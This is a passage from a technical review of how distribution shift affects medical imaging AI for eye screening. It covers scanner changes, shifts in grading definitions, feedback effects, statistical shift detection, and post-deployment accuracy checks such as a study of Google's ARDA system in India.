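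0.488 × 5.5% + 0.512 × 46.6% = 26.5%.

With the retrained version's 3.4% error rate on the Spectralis, the total would be 4.4%. Both totals are rough because the Spectralis rates come from only 116 patients and the newer Topcon models may have different error rates.

The pandemic changed the mix of patients at about the same time as the scanners changed. England had three lockdowns between March 2020 and July 2021, and Moorfields cut back on non-urgent visits. The number of new patients dropped sharply in 2020 and had not returned to its 2019 level by the end of the study period. The hospital also made more use of virtual clinics, in which staff scan the patient and a doctor reviews the results later. Ong and colleagues think the severity of disease at first visits may have shifted, but they do not measure it. Patients with urgent symptoms were probably more likely to come during lockdowns,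 and others may have arrived later with more advanced disease.

If a model's accuracy changed after 2020, comparing the years before and after could not show whether the scanner or the patients caused the change. Comparing the scanners within a single year would be better, because the pandemic affected the patients scanned on each. At Moorfields, the choice of manufacturer does not depend on the site, which makes this comparison fairer, but staff might still choose a scanner to suit the patient. Scanning the same patients on both machines would avoid this problem.

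Missing records can hide other shifts. Age and sex stayed fairly constant, but ethnicity is unknown for 47% of the patients, and this share has been rising, so the ethnic mix could have changed substantially without the records showing it. Only a quarter of patients have a structured diagnosis record for macular disease at their first visit, partly because doctors differ in how they enter diagnoses. If the doctors who run virtual clinics record diagnoses more or less fully than other doctors, a test that uses these labels would also select different kinds of patients before and after 2020.

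### When graders move the line

Labels can change while the patients, scanners and photographs stay the same. This is concept shift, and it happens most obviously when a programme adopts another definition of disease. *Screening Intervals for Diabetic Retinopathy and Implications for Care* cites a study of 63,622 diabetic screenings, of which 25% found some retinopathy, 4.9% found referable disease and 0.60% found sight-threatening disease. That study counted only proliferative retinopathy and treatable disease of the macula as sight-threatening. Pitt and colleagues use "sight-threatening" for everything that an English programme would refer. A developer who combined data from the two studies without checking the definitions would give similar eyes opposite labels.

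Countries also use different referral criteria, and the Dutch study of IDx-DR showed how much the choice of criteria can change measured sensitivity. A company that sells one product in several countries may therefore need a separate threshold and a separate test for each country's criteria.

The definitions used for retinopathy of prematurity have changed repeatedly. The international classification dates from 1984, and its 2005 revision added pre-plus disease, according to *Research hotspots and trends in retinopathy of prematurity from 2003 to 2022*. The standard for treatment was once "threshold" disease, which required stage 3 disease over a large part of the retina's edge, together with plus disease. The later definition of type 1 disease includes stage 2 in the middle zone with plus disease. In an old dataset labeled by the "threshold" standard, such an eye would be marked as not needing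 treatment, but doctors would now treat it within days.

Even definitions in current use can conflict. Derks and colleagues count any retinopathy with pre-plus vessels as more-than-mild disease. "Referral-warranted" disease, a term from American telemedicine research, requires plus disease, stage 3 or disease in the innermost zone. An infant with stage 2 disease and pre-plus vessels in the middle zone is therefore positive under the first definition but negative under the second.

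Experts' judgements can also drift when the written definition stays the same. Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked experts in 2007 and again in 2016 to classify the same 34 photographs as normal, pre-plus or plus. In 2016 the average grade was higher for 30 of the photographs, and the experts called fewer images normal and more plus. Some of the change could come from differences between the two panels, but chance is unlikely to explain a shift in the same direction for so many images.

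The experts of 2016 largely agreed with those of 2007 on the order of the images from mildest to most severe (correlation 0.94), but they drew the line for plus disease at a milder stage. Individual experts at any one time seem to differ for the same reason, as *SmartPlus* attributes their disagreement mainly to different cutoffs between the levels of abnormality.

Suppose software scores vessels from 1 to 9, and experts used to diagnose plus disease above 6 but now do so above 5. In a set of examinations, 20 have scores above 6 and another 20 have scores between 5 and 6. Software that flags scores above 6 used to find all 20 cases of plus disease but now finds 20 of 40, so its sensitivity has dropped from 100% to 50% even though the scores haven't changed. The AUC is still perfect, so lowering the threshold to 5 would restore sensitivity to 100% without retraining.

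Whether to lower the cutoff is a medical question. Moleta and colleagues' study shows that experts' practice changed, but it does not show that infants benefit from the earlier diagnosis. If the lower cutoff leads to unnecessary treatment, a model that still follows the 2007 standard could be better for patients than one that matches today's experts.

### When the software changes its own patients

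Once a clinic acts on a model's results, the model influences which patients return. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have referable disease, and the software detects 90 of those cases and misses 10. The 90 patients whose disease was detected move to hospital care. The 10 whose disease was missed return the next year with the 900 healthy patients, 30 of whom have since developed the disease.

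The software finds 27 of the 30 new cases. If it misses the same 10 people again, it detects 27 of 40 cases, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 68%. The software still works as well as before on new cases, but its earlier referrals have removed the patients whose disease it could recognize. If the missed disease had become more obvious and the software caught half of the old cases in the second year, sensitivity would be 80%.

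Repeated errors would be especially harmful if a programme let software decide who qualifies for two-yearly appointments. If the software missed 10% of people with referable disease and its errors were independent, 1% of them would get two wrong "clear" results in a row. If it always misread the same eyes, 10% would, and each of them would then wait two years for their next screening. Pitt and colleagues suggest using automated grading instead to make it affordable to keep screening yearly.

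Using a risk model to reduce eye examinations for premature infants could hide the model's mistakes. Shaw reports that giving low-risk infants only one examination would have avoided 38% of examinations in Nepal, 45% in India and 51% in Mongolia. The researchers could calculate the model's sensitivity, which was 100%, because every programme had continued to examine infants the model would have classified as low-risk. If hospitals stopped the later examinations, they would discover a missed case only when someone noticed that the child could not see well. Future training data would also lack later photographs of these infants.

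The software also affects which images get a label. If specialists examine only flagged patients, all the new labels come from images above the operating threshold. Because the software selected these images using the image alone, p(y|x) is the same among them as among all images, and the difference between the two groups is covariate shift. But importance weighting fails, because images below the threshold have no chance of getting a label. A human check of a random 10% of unflagged patients, each given a weight of ten, would fix this in principle. In the example, 82 of the 820 unflagged patients would be checked in the first year, and they would include only about one of the 10 missed cases.

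The software can influence the diagnoses used to evaluate it. Coyner, Young and colleagues, in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis*, found that doctors diagnosed plus disease better when they could see the software's score. That may well help infants, given how much experts disagree. But if a hospital then uses those doctors' diagnoses as the reference standard, it is partly comparing the software with itself. If the software overrates vascular severity in photographs from a new camera, doctors who trust the score may overrate it too, and the measured accuracy would not fall. A fair measurement would require some graders to assess the photographs without seeing the score.

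## Detecting a shift from the images themselves

Specialists' diagnoses may arrive late, cover only flagged patients or be influenced by the software's own scores. Images avoid these problems because every visit produces them. Comparing new images with the source images can show whether the software is receiving the kind of input its developers tested it on, but it cannot measure accuracy.

### Charts of ages, cameras, rejections and flags

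The simplest check uses data a clinic already records, such as patients' ages, the camera model, the share of images the software rejects and the share of patients it flags. A control chart plots a measure such as the rejection rate over time and marks limits that chance alone would rarely cross, often three standard deviations either side of the usual value.

Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients a week and normally flags 18% of them. The upper limit for a single week is then 29.5%. If the true rate rises to 26%, as in the clinic with the new camera and older patients, about one week in five will cross the limit, so the first alarm will take about five weeks on average. If the clinic pools ten weeks of patients, the limit falls to 21.6%, and a rate of 26% will almost certainly cross it.

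Control charts also work with measurements that a program computes from the images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days of monitoring with 100 images a day. The charts detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a switch from one X-ray collection to another.

A chart can only show changes in what someone chose to record. It would miss the Heyex upgrade, which changed exported OCT scans while the patients and scanners stayed the same. Roschewitz and colleagues add that statistics on age or sex cannot reveal a prevalence shift.

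The flag rate changes with prevalence, but another change can cancel the effect. Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 5% just as a new camera raises the false positive rate from 10% to 14.2%. With sensitivity still at 90%, the software flags 45 diseased and 135 healthy patients per 1,000. The total of 180 is the same as before, but PPV has halved from 50% to 25%.

### Outlier detectors

An outlier detector scores each image by how much it differs from the source images, and the clinic sets aside those above a threshold. Machine-learning papers call this out-of-distribution detection. Screening software needs a check like this because an ordinary network gives an answer for any picture. *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2021) reports that a standard classifier will confidently label a picture that isn't of a retina as referable retinopathy.

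Their system used one network to grade retinopathy and a second to measure how unfamiliar the image was. They trained both on 89,413 photographs from Singapore's national screening programme. The second network also received 25,000 everyday pictures and 1,200 retinal photographs from a different collection, Kaggle, as examples of outliers. They then set the second network's threshold to reject 5% of new Singapore photographs.

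| Test images | Rejected as outliers |
|---|---|
| Everyday objects and scenes | 100% |
| Textures | 97.7% |
| Retinal photographs, Kaggle | 90.9% |
| Retinal photographs, Mayuri | 21.4% |
| Retinal photographs, Messidor | 17.1% |

The detector rejected nearly all the Kaggle photographs because its training data included examples from that collection. It accepted about four in five photographs from the two retinal collections that were not in its training data. The grading network performed worse on those photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 on Messidor and 0.88 on Mayuri, compared with 0.93 in Singapore. Newer work often sets an easier task. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests whether models can separate colour fundus photographs from other images, such as brain scans, skin photographs and ultra-wide-field pictures of the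 retina.

Outlier detectors have more trouble with subgroup shift, in which every new image resembles some of the source images. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Their detector treated a digit as an outlier if the classifier was not confident about it, with the threshold set to accept 95% of source images. When they trained the classifier without any 5s and then showed it only 5s, the detector caught 80% of them. When the source images included 5s, it caught 4%, which is no better than chance. The second classifier had learned to recognize 5s, so it was confident about them even though the mix of digits had changed completely. Similarly, one hazy photograph of a 78-year-old's retina isn't unusual, but it would be unusual for half of a clinic's photographs to look like that.

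A group of images can reveal a shift even when a detector misses it in most of the individual images. The detector in Singapore missed 83% of the 1,200 Messidor photographs, but it rejected about 205 of them, and it would have rejected only about 60 of the same number from its own programme. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Counting rejected images would not have helped with the 5s, though, because the detector rejected them no more often than the source digits.

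### Comparing two groups of images

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that the source distribution P and the target distribution Q are equal. The test calculates a statistic, a single number that tends to be larger when the two sets differ more, then works out how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large.

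A permutation test answers the second question by pooling the two sets of images, shuffling them into two new sets of the same sizes, recalculating the statistic, and repeating this many times. If the real statistic is 0.30 and 12 of 999 shuffles give 0.30 or more, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999) = 0.013. At the usual 5% significance level, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a detected shift, so the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of real shifts it detects.

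When patients have several images each, shuffling the images individually makes the test give too many false alarms. Photographs of one person are more alike than photographs of two people, so separating them makes chance differences look smaller than they are. Working with mammograms, Roschewitz and colleagues kept the four images of each examination together during shuffling. An eye clinic would need to do the same with each patient's photographs.

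The images also have to be reduced to a few numbers first. A 512 × 512-pixel colour photograph consists of 786,432 numbers, and with a few hundred photographs, most differences between individual pixels are noise. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* compares three ways to reduce the images.

**A classifier that tells source from target.** The researchers train a new network to guess which set an image came from. If the sets come from the same distribution, nothing distinguishes them and the network can only guess. They then run it on images held back from training. If f is the network's output before conversion to a probability, the statistic is the difference between the two average outputs:

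t = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yⱼ)

where the x are m source images and the y are m target images. Testing on held-back images is essential, because a large network can memorize which set each training image belongs to even when the sets don't differ.

**A deep-kernel test.** A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two images are. The test compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

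MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here E stands for an average over pairs, x and x′ are different source images, and y and y′ are different target images. If the average similarity is 0.6 between source images, 0.7 between target images, and 0.5 between a source and a target image, then MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is 0. The name comes from an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest gap between the source and target averages of any function in a class determined by the kernel.

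"Deep" means that a neural network supplies part of the kernel. The network turns each image into 128 numbers and is trained to make the MMD between source and target as large as possible. Comparing every pair of images takes so much memory that the researchers had to shrink the photographs to 96 × 96 pixels.

**Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's own outputs.** The third method uses the retinopathy model that is being monitored. For each photograph, the model gives a probability for each of five grades. For each grade c, the test compares the share of source and target images with a probability at or below s, and takes the largest gap at any value of s:

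t_c = max over s of |F_source,c(s) − F_target,c(s)|

If 80% of source images but only 65% of target images have a probability of moderate retinopathy below 0.2, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The researchers ran one test for each of the five grades, so they set the p-value threshold for each test at 0.01 instead of 0.05.

None of the methods needs a diagnosis for a target image, but their other requirements differ:

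| Method | Needed for training | Needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Source and target images, no diagnoses | More source and target images |
| Deep kernel | Source and target images, no diagnoses | More source and target images |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Source images with diagnoses, which the model's developer already has | Source and target images |

The third method is therefore the easiest to start using at a new clinic, but it can only detect a shift that changes the model's outputs.

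### The experiment on 130,486 retinal photographs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens tried all three methods on 130,486 photographs of 31,805 patients from Californian clinics. They simulated each subgroup shift by drawing the target set from a single group. For example, the source contained photographs of adequate, good and excellent quality, while the target contained only adequate ones. Other targets contained only patients with another eye disease, only women, or only one ethnic group. They drew many samples of each kind and counted how often each test flagged a shift.

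The classifier was the best method overall. With 500 images from each side for training and 500 more for the test, or 1,000 in all, it detected every simulated shift in image quality and in other eye disease. The next table shows its detection rates with 1,000 training images and different numbers of test images from each side:

| Shift | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
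| Other eye disease | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Image quality | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Sex | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The detection rates for a shift in patients' sex are about what false alarms alone would produce. The classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift 79% of the time, and the other two methods failed even then. People cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, so the difference the network eventually found must be subtle.

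Photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the source data, were far easier to detect. The classifier and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected this shift every time with about 50 test images. The classifier needed only 100 training images from the source data and 100 from the shifted data.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests also detected every shift involving other eye disease from 100 test images, probably because drusen and similar signs change the model's predictions. The deep kernel did worst on image quality, detecting 42% of shifts with 500 test images. It uses small pictures, but the classifier still reached 98% with pictures of the same size, so size is not the main reason. The classifier's design also mattered. A simple four-layer network detected only 18% of the quality shifts that the full-sized network always caught.

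These rates are for extreme shifts, in which one group makes up the whole target. If a new group supplies only 10% of the target's images and the other 90% resemble the source, the gap between the average outputs is a tenth as large. Because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, the test needs about 100 times as many images to detect that gap equally often. Detecting the quality shift 81% of the time, which took 100 test images, would then take about 10,000.

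North East London has about 100,000 visits a year, so it reaches 1,000 in under four days. A small practice might need a year, and by then the shift could have affected every patient it screened. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) also needed many images to detect a shift, in their case in chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario. With 4,000 images in each set, their best method detected an increase in male patients only when 40% of the target sample had been replaced with men. With 500 images, it missed every increase they tried, up to 50%.

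### Why rare groups are easier to detect

In the Californian data, every method detected shifts towards White, African-descent and Asian patients more easily than a shift towards Latin American patients, whose images made up 69% of the training data. The classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect the shift towards Latin American patients almost every time, and the other methods could not detect it.

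A short calculation explains most of this. Let g be the group's share of the source, and suppose the target contains only that group. The source average already includes the group, so

target average − source average = (1 − g) × (group's average − everyone else's average).

The value of 1 − g is 0.31 for Latin American patients, who account for 69% of the source images, and 0.89 for White patients, who account for 11%. If both groups looked equally different from everyone else, a shift to Latin American patients would produce about a third of the gap produced by a shift to White patients, and detecting it would take about eight times as many test images. This also helps explain the poor results for sex, because 60% of the source images already came from women.

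Rarity is only part of the explanation. The values of 1 − g for White, African-descent and Asian patients are almost the same (0.89, 0.92 and 0.94), yet the classifier needed 100 training images for a perfect detection rate for White patients and 500 for the other two groups. The remaining difference must come from how the photographs look or from chance. Results for chest X-rays are also mixed. Kore and colleagues could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, who were 6% of the population, but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, who were 62%. But they detected increases in inpatients (57% of the population) more easily than in outpatients (19%).

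A shift is easier to detect from images when a clinic starts to see more patients from a group that the developer hardly tested than when a minority stops coming. In the second case, the remaining patients look much like the source population. For example, if some patients miss their screening because the nearest clinic has closed, the remaining images may give little sign of it.

### False alarms in repeated tests

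A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low for a single test, but monitoring repeats the test. A clinic that tests every week at the 5% level, with nothing changing, should expect

52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year.

If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%.

Real weekly tests are rarely independent, because they usually compare each week's images with the same source sample. If that sample is slightly unusual, false alarms will cluster. The expected number of false alarms a year remains 2.6, but the chance of at least one is no longer 93%.

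The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/52 = 0.00096 per week. The chance of any false alarm in a year is then at most 5%. A permutation test with 999 shuffles would never raise an alarm at this level, since its smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. It would need at least 1,039 shuffles.

The correction also lowers the test's power. Suppose a weekly test detects a certain shift 80% of the time at the 5% level, and its statistic follows a bell curve. At the corrected level, it detects the same shift only 31% of the time and would need about 2.2 times as many images a week to get back to 80%. A lasting shift, such as one caused by a new camera, would mostly just be detected later, after a little over three weeks on average instead of just over one. A temporary problem, such as a week with a dirty lens, would probably go unnoticed.

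Testing ten patient groups separately would mean 520 tests a year, with 26 false alarms expected. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. These methods lose less statistical power when many monitors run at once.

Other methods let a clinic check as often as it likes. They can be described as betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new image at fair odds. If nothing has changed, no strategy can be expected to make money, and an alarm set to go off when the total reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so.

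The calculation is harder when every new image is compared with the same limited set of source images. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the correct odds for this case. They also prove that a source set of fixed size limits the power of any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution, however many target images arrive. A manufacturer that keeps only a few hundred validation images for comparison therefore cannot make up for the small set by monitoring longer.

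Adding new images to the source set would enlarge it, but after a shift some of them would come from the changed population and hide the change. Comparing each month with a recent one can also miss gradual change. If patients get slightly older every month, neighbouring months may never differ enough to trigger an alarm, even after several years.

Another option is to control the average time between false alarms, which is 20 weeks for independent weekly tests at the 5% level. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) does this with a monitor that keeps updating its estimate of what has changed. The monitor detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed estimate in three datasets, including one from software that writes up medical consultations. No one has yet shown how much time these methods would save on retinal photographs.

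### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

An alarm shows that the images differ but not why. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure that uses two tests, which respond to different changes, to classify a shift as prevalence shift, covariate shift or both. It requires no diagnoses from the target data.

The first is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's outputs, which detects changes in prevalence well because more disease means more high scores. The second applies the MMD to features, the short numerical summary that a separate network produces for each image. That network was trained without labels, so its features also capture properties unrelated to the disease. In mammograms from 250 examinations, the output test detected only 25% of simulated scanner changes, while feature tests using any trained network detected at least 80%.

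The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both tests, with a Bonferroni correction. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate the target's prevalence from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the source images to match that prevalence. If the source has 10% disease and the estimate is 20%, a new sample of 1,000 would contain 200 diseased and 800 healthy eyes.
4. Repeat the tests with the resampled source. If the features no longer differ, the cause is prevalence shift alone. If they still differ, there is covariate shift. There is also prevalence shift if the outputs differed before the resampling and now match.

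The second step is a refined version of estimating prevalence from the flag rate. For each diagnosis i, it looks for the ratio wᵢ of target to source prevalence that satisfies

source share of i = average over target images of p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x),

where p(i|x) is the model's probability for diagnosis i. Multiplying wᵢ by the source share gives the target share. Like the simpler formula, this assumes that the images typical of each diagnosis have not changed. It also needs calibrated probabilities.

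For the retinal experiment, the team combined three public collections from the United States, India and France and varied how much each contributed. The procedure correctly identified this covariate shift every time with 250 target images. With 1,000, it was also right every time when prevalence changed too. Prevalence shift alone was harder to identify. Averaged over eye, breast and chest images, the procedure identified 85% of these shifts with 500 target images and 95% with 1,000. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues published a shorter version of the work that used fewer chest X-ray datasets and reported 91% with 500 images.

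The perfect retinal scores come from an easy comparison. The three collections range from high-quality photographs to pictures taken with phones, so their differences are probably much larger than those between two clinical cameras. The choice of network probably explains why the feature test succeeded here when the MMD did poorly on the Californian photographs. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens trained a new network for every comparison, while Roschewitz and colleagues used a ready-made one, which worked well even though it was trained on pictures of everyday objects. The ready-made network is also more practical for continuous monitoring because it needs no training when new images arrive.

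The clinic with 260 flags per 1,000 shows how the procedure can go wrong. Suppose the new camera has added spots to images of healthy eyes and prevalence is still 10%. The second step assumes that healthy eyes look the same as before, so it estimates a prevalence of 20%. The third step resamples the source to that prevalence, which raises its flag rate to 26%, the same as the target's. The outputs now match, but the features still differ because the camera is new. The procedure therefore reports both kinds of shift when only the camera has changed. A model with detailed scores would do better than one that outputs only yes or no, since false spots might produce a different spread of scores from real disease.

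Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure cannot tell a change in patients from a change of camera, since both are classed as covariate shift. They suggest adding recorded patient data. If the clinic still uses the old camera for some patients, it could also test their photographs separately. If those photographs match the source data, the new camera is the more likely cause of the shift.

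### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

The main objection to all these methods is that they detect changes in the images rather than the errors that affect patients. In the experiment on Californian photographs, the shift in the sex ratio took 30,000 images to detect but would have done no harm, because the retinopathy model was equally sensitive for women and men. The classifier easily detected the shift towards patients with other eye diseases, but that shift would have raised the model's sensitivity.

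In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built an extreme example with chest X-rays. The last layer of a network multiplies the features h by a table of weights W and adds a constant, so the outputs are z = Wh + b. A change δ in the features leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0. They made six such changes. A monitor that used the features raised an alarm for all six, and one that used the outputs raised none. Both monitors worked correctly, but the first would have led a hospital to investigate six changes that had no effect on the outputs.

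These changes would not happen by accident, so the team also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the features was in directions that do not affect the last layer's output. The size of the change in the features did not help predict how much the accuracy of the model's probabilities would suffer, but the change in the model's average output predicted this fairly well. For losses in AUC, however, a feature measure was the best predictor, and the average output was worse than guessing the mean loss. The right monitor for a hospital therefore depends on which kind of error it most wants to avoid.

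Kore and colleagues observed a real shift of this kind. When Covid-19 reached Ontario, chest X-rays changed in ways obvious to radiologists, and the monitoring detected the change after some delay. The model's average AUC hardly changed. They still argue for monitoring the images, mainly because diagnoses can take weeks or cost too much to collect regularly. A hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for them.

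They also point out that a drift in the patients can make the accuracy checks misleading. If specialists check 90 clear and 10 hazy photographs every month, the software that misreads 5% of clear photographs and 20% of hazy ones will have a measured error rate of 6.5%. The measured rate will stay at 6.5% even after hazy photographs have risen to half of the total and the true rate has reached 12.5%. Monitoring the images would show that the sample needs to change.

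These tests can also miss harmful changes, and that half of the objection is harder to answer. A new grading rule can lower sensitivity without altering any photographs, so none of the tests would detect it. They can also miss serious harm to a small group. If a new group makes up 2% of patients and the software misses most of its disease, the group produces only a fiftieth of the gap it would if it made up all the patients. By the earlier calculation, detecting that smaller gap takes about 2,500 times as many test images.

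Several newer methods aim to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. The method in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which is for models that use tables of data, raises an alarm only when it detects a shift and the model's confidence has dropped. On average, this raised the share of harmless shifts that caused no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But the method detected just 29% of harmful shifts in a set of heart disease records. Confidence may also be a poor guide for retinal software, since Nandy and colleagues' standard classifier confidently found retinopathy in pictures of other things.

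*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that the error rate has not risen by more than a set tolerance. The test raises an alarm only when the evidence contradicts this hypothesis. Whether the error rate has risen is much closer to what a clinic wants to know, but the test depends on accurate estimates of that rate. If a programme has changed its grading rule, the estimates will be wrong until someone grades new photographs by the new rule.

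## Checking performance after deployment and correcting the model

A test on unlabelled images can show that a clinic's photographs have changed. To measure sensitivity or specificity directly, someone has to grade new photographs, including some from patients the software passed as healthy. The grader should preferably not see the software's result.

### Why diagnoses of flagged patients are not enough

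Specialists examine flagged patients anyway, so a programme can calculate the PPV from their diagnoses without arranging extra examinations. These diagnoses don't show how much disease the software missed. Suppose 90 of a clinic's 180 flagged patients have referable disease. Sensitivity is 90% if the software missed 10 other cases and 50% if it missed 90, but the specialists' records are the same either way.

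The problem is worst when no person looks at the images that the software clears. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, points out that hospitals usually check quality by looking for discrepancies between radiologists' reports, which is impossible when no radiologist has reported on the image. It suggests that radiologists report on a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. Incident reports from staff are unlikely to be enough, because staff report few of their problems with medical devices.

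### Google's system in southern India

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used random sampling to check ARDA, a system Google developed with its sister company Verily. Aravind Eye Hospitals has used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. The study team included staff from all three organizations and believes this is the first large study of how an approved ophthalmology AI product performed after deployment.

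About once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, the team drew a random sample of roughly 400 photographs from all sites using ARDA. The published results cover the 4,537 photographs from Aravind, one per patient, taken at 45 sites. These patients were about 0.8% of the people screened. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. They judged 3,941 gradable, and 146 of these showed severe or proliferative retinopathy.

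| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | The same or macular oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% (92.6–99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0–97.4%) |
| Specificity | 96.4% (95.7–97.0%) | 94.9% (94.1–95.7%) |
| PPV | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Patients with the disease not referred | 0% | 3.7% |

ARDA graded four severe cases as moderate. All four patients were still referred, because the programme refers anyone with moderate retinopathy, macular oedema or an ungradable photograph. There were no missed referrals in 146 cases, but the true rate of missed referrals could be as high as 2.5%.

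The 97.0% sensitivity appears to leave out some severe cases. Four errors in 146 cases would give 97.3%, whereas four in about 134 gives 97.0%. ARDA probably rejected the other dozen as ungradable, which would mean it recognized about 130 of the 146 cases (89%) as severe. The referral rule kept the patients safe, but it produces many referrals. Based on ARDA's grades, at least 36% of the photographs required a referral, and more than half of those were ones it could not grade. ARDA rejected 21% of all photographs and 33% of those from patients over 60, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13% of all photographs.

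The reference standard also made the test somewhat easier. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. They had no OCT scans, so they identified macular oedema from exudates in the photographs.

Even so, this is strong evidence that ARDA worked well on average for Aravind's patients. It is much weaker evidence about drift, because the article reports a single sensitivity for all four and a half years. If all four errors had occurred in the final year, when there would have been about 29 severe cases, sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to 86% that year, but the combined figure would still have been 97.0%.

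Reporting each quarter separately would not have solved this. With about eight severe cases a quarter, even detecting all of them would be compatible with a true sensitivity of 63%. Longer periods can be more informative. Brant and colleagues cite a Thai study in which the sensitivity of Google's system for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0% at a group's first screening to 90.1% at the second, while specificity stayed at 98%. Sensitivity may have fallen because patients with obvious disease had moved to hospital care after the first screening.

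### How many photographs a check needs

Suppose a programme wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from p₀ = 97% to p₁ = 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of diseased patients it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. This gives

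n = [(1.645 × 0.171 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.07]² = 58,

or about 60 severe cases. (The exact answer is 66, with an alarm at five or more misses, because misses come in whole numbers.) At a prevalence of 3.7%, finding 60 cases takes 60/0.037, or about 1,600 gradable patients.

Smaller falls and rarer disease raise the cost quickly:

| Sensitivity falls from 97% to | Severe cases needed | Gradable patients at 3.7% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
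|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25 | 700 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 60 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| 94% | 260 | 7,000 | 26,000 |

Including patients with ungradable photographs raises the 1,600 patients to almost 1,900, and three graders would have to make about 5,600 assessments. Collecting the photographs would take nearly two years at the rate Aravind's entered the study. A seven-point drop in specificity would be much easier to detect, requiring only about 70 gradable patients, because nearly all of them are free of severe disease.

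These numbers apply only if the old sensitivity is known to be exactly 97%. If the programme has to estimate it from an earlier sample, it needs about 150 severe cases from each period. The Indian study had 146 in total. Splitting them in half would have given only about an even chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 90%.

Small clinics see too few cases to check an AI product's performance alone. The practice in Midland, Western Australia, found two patients with referable disease in six months, so it would need about 15 years to find the 60 needed for one check. Cases have also been scarce across the United States. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients that recorded only 3,440 AI eye screenings from 2019 to 2023. At 3.7% prevalence, those screenings would include about 127 severe cases, which is enough to check one product twice, but the cases are split among several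 products.

Clinics can pool their samples, but pooling hides failures at individual sites and in patient groups. If sensitivity at one of 45 equally large sites fell from 97% to 50%, pooled sensitivity would fall only to 96%. To get 1,600 gradable patients from a group that makes up 5% of the population, a simple random sample would need about 32,000 people. A programme that knows who belongs to the group can sample it directly and grade only 1,600. But to check ten groups and keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it needs about 100 severe cases in each group instead of 60.

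Reusing specialists' diagnoses for the patients whom ARDA graded as severe would save little work, because those patients are only about 7% of gradable patients and the cases it missed are among the other 93%. Grading the most likely misses first would save more. All four of ARDA's errors were among the 417 photographs it had graded as moderate, so a programme could check every photograph with that grade and only one in 20 of those graded as mild or healthy.

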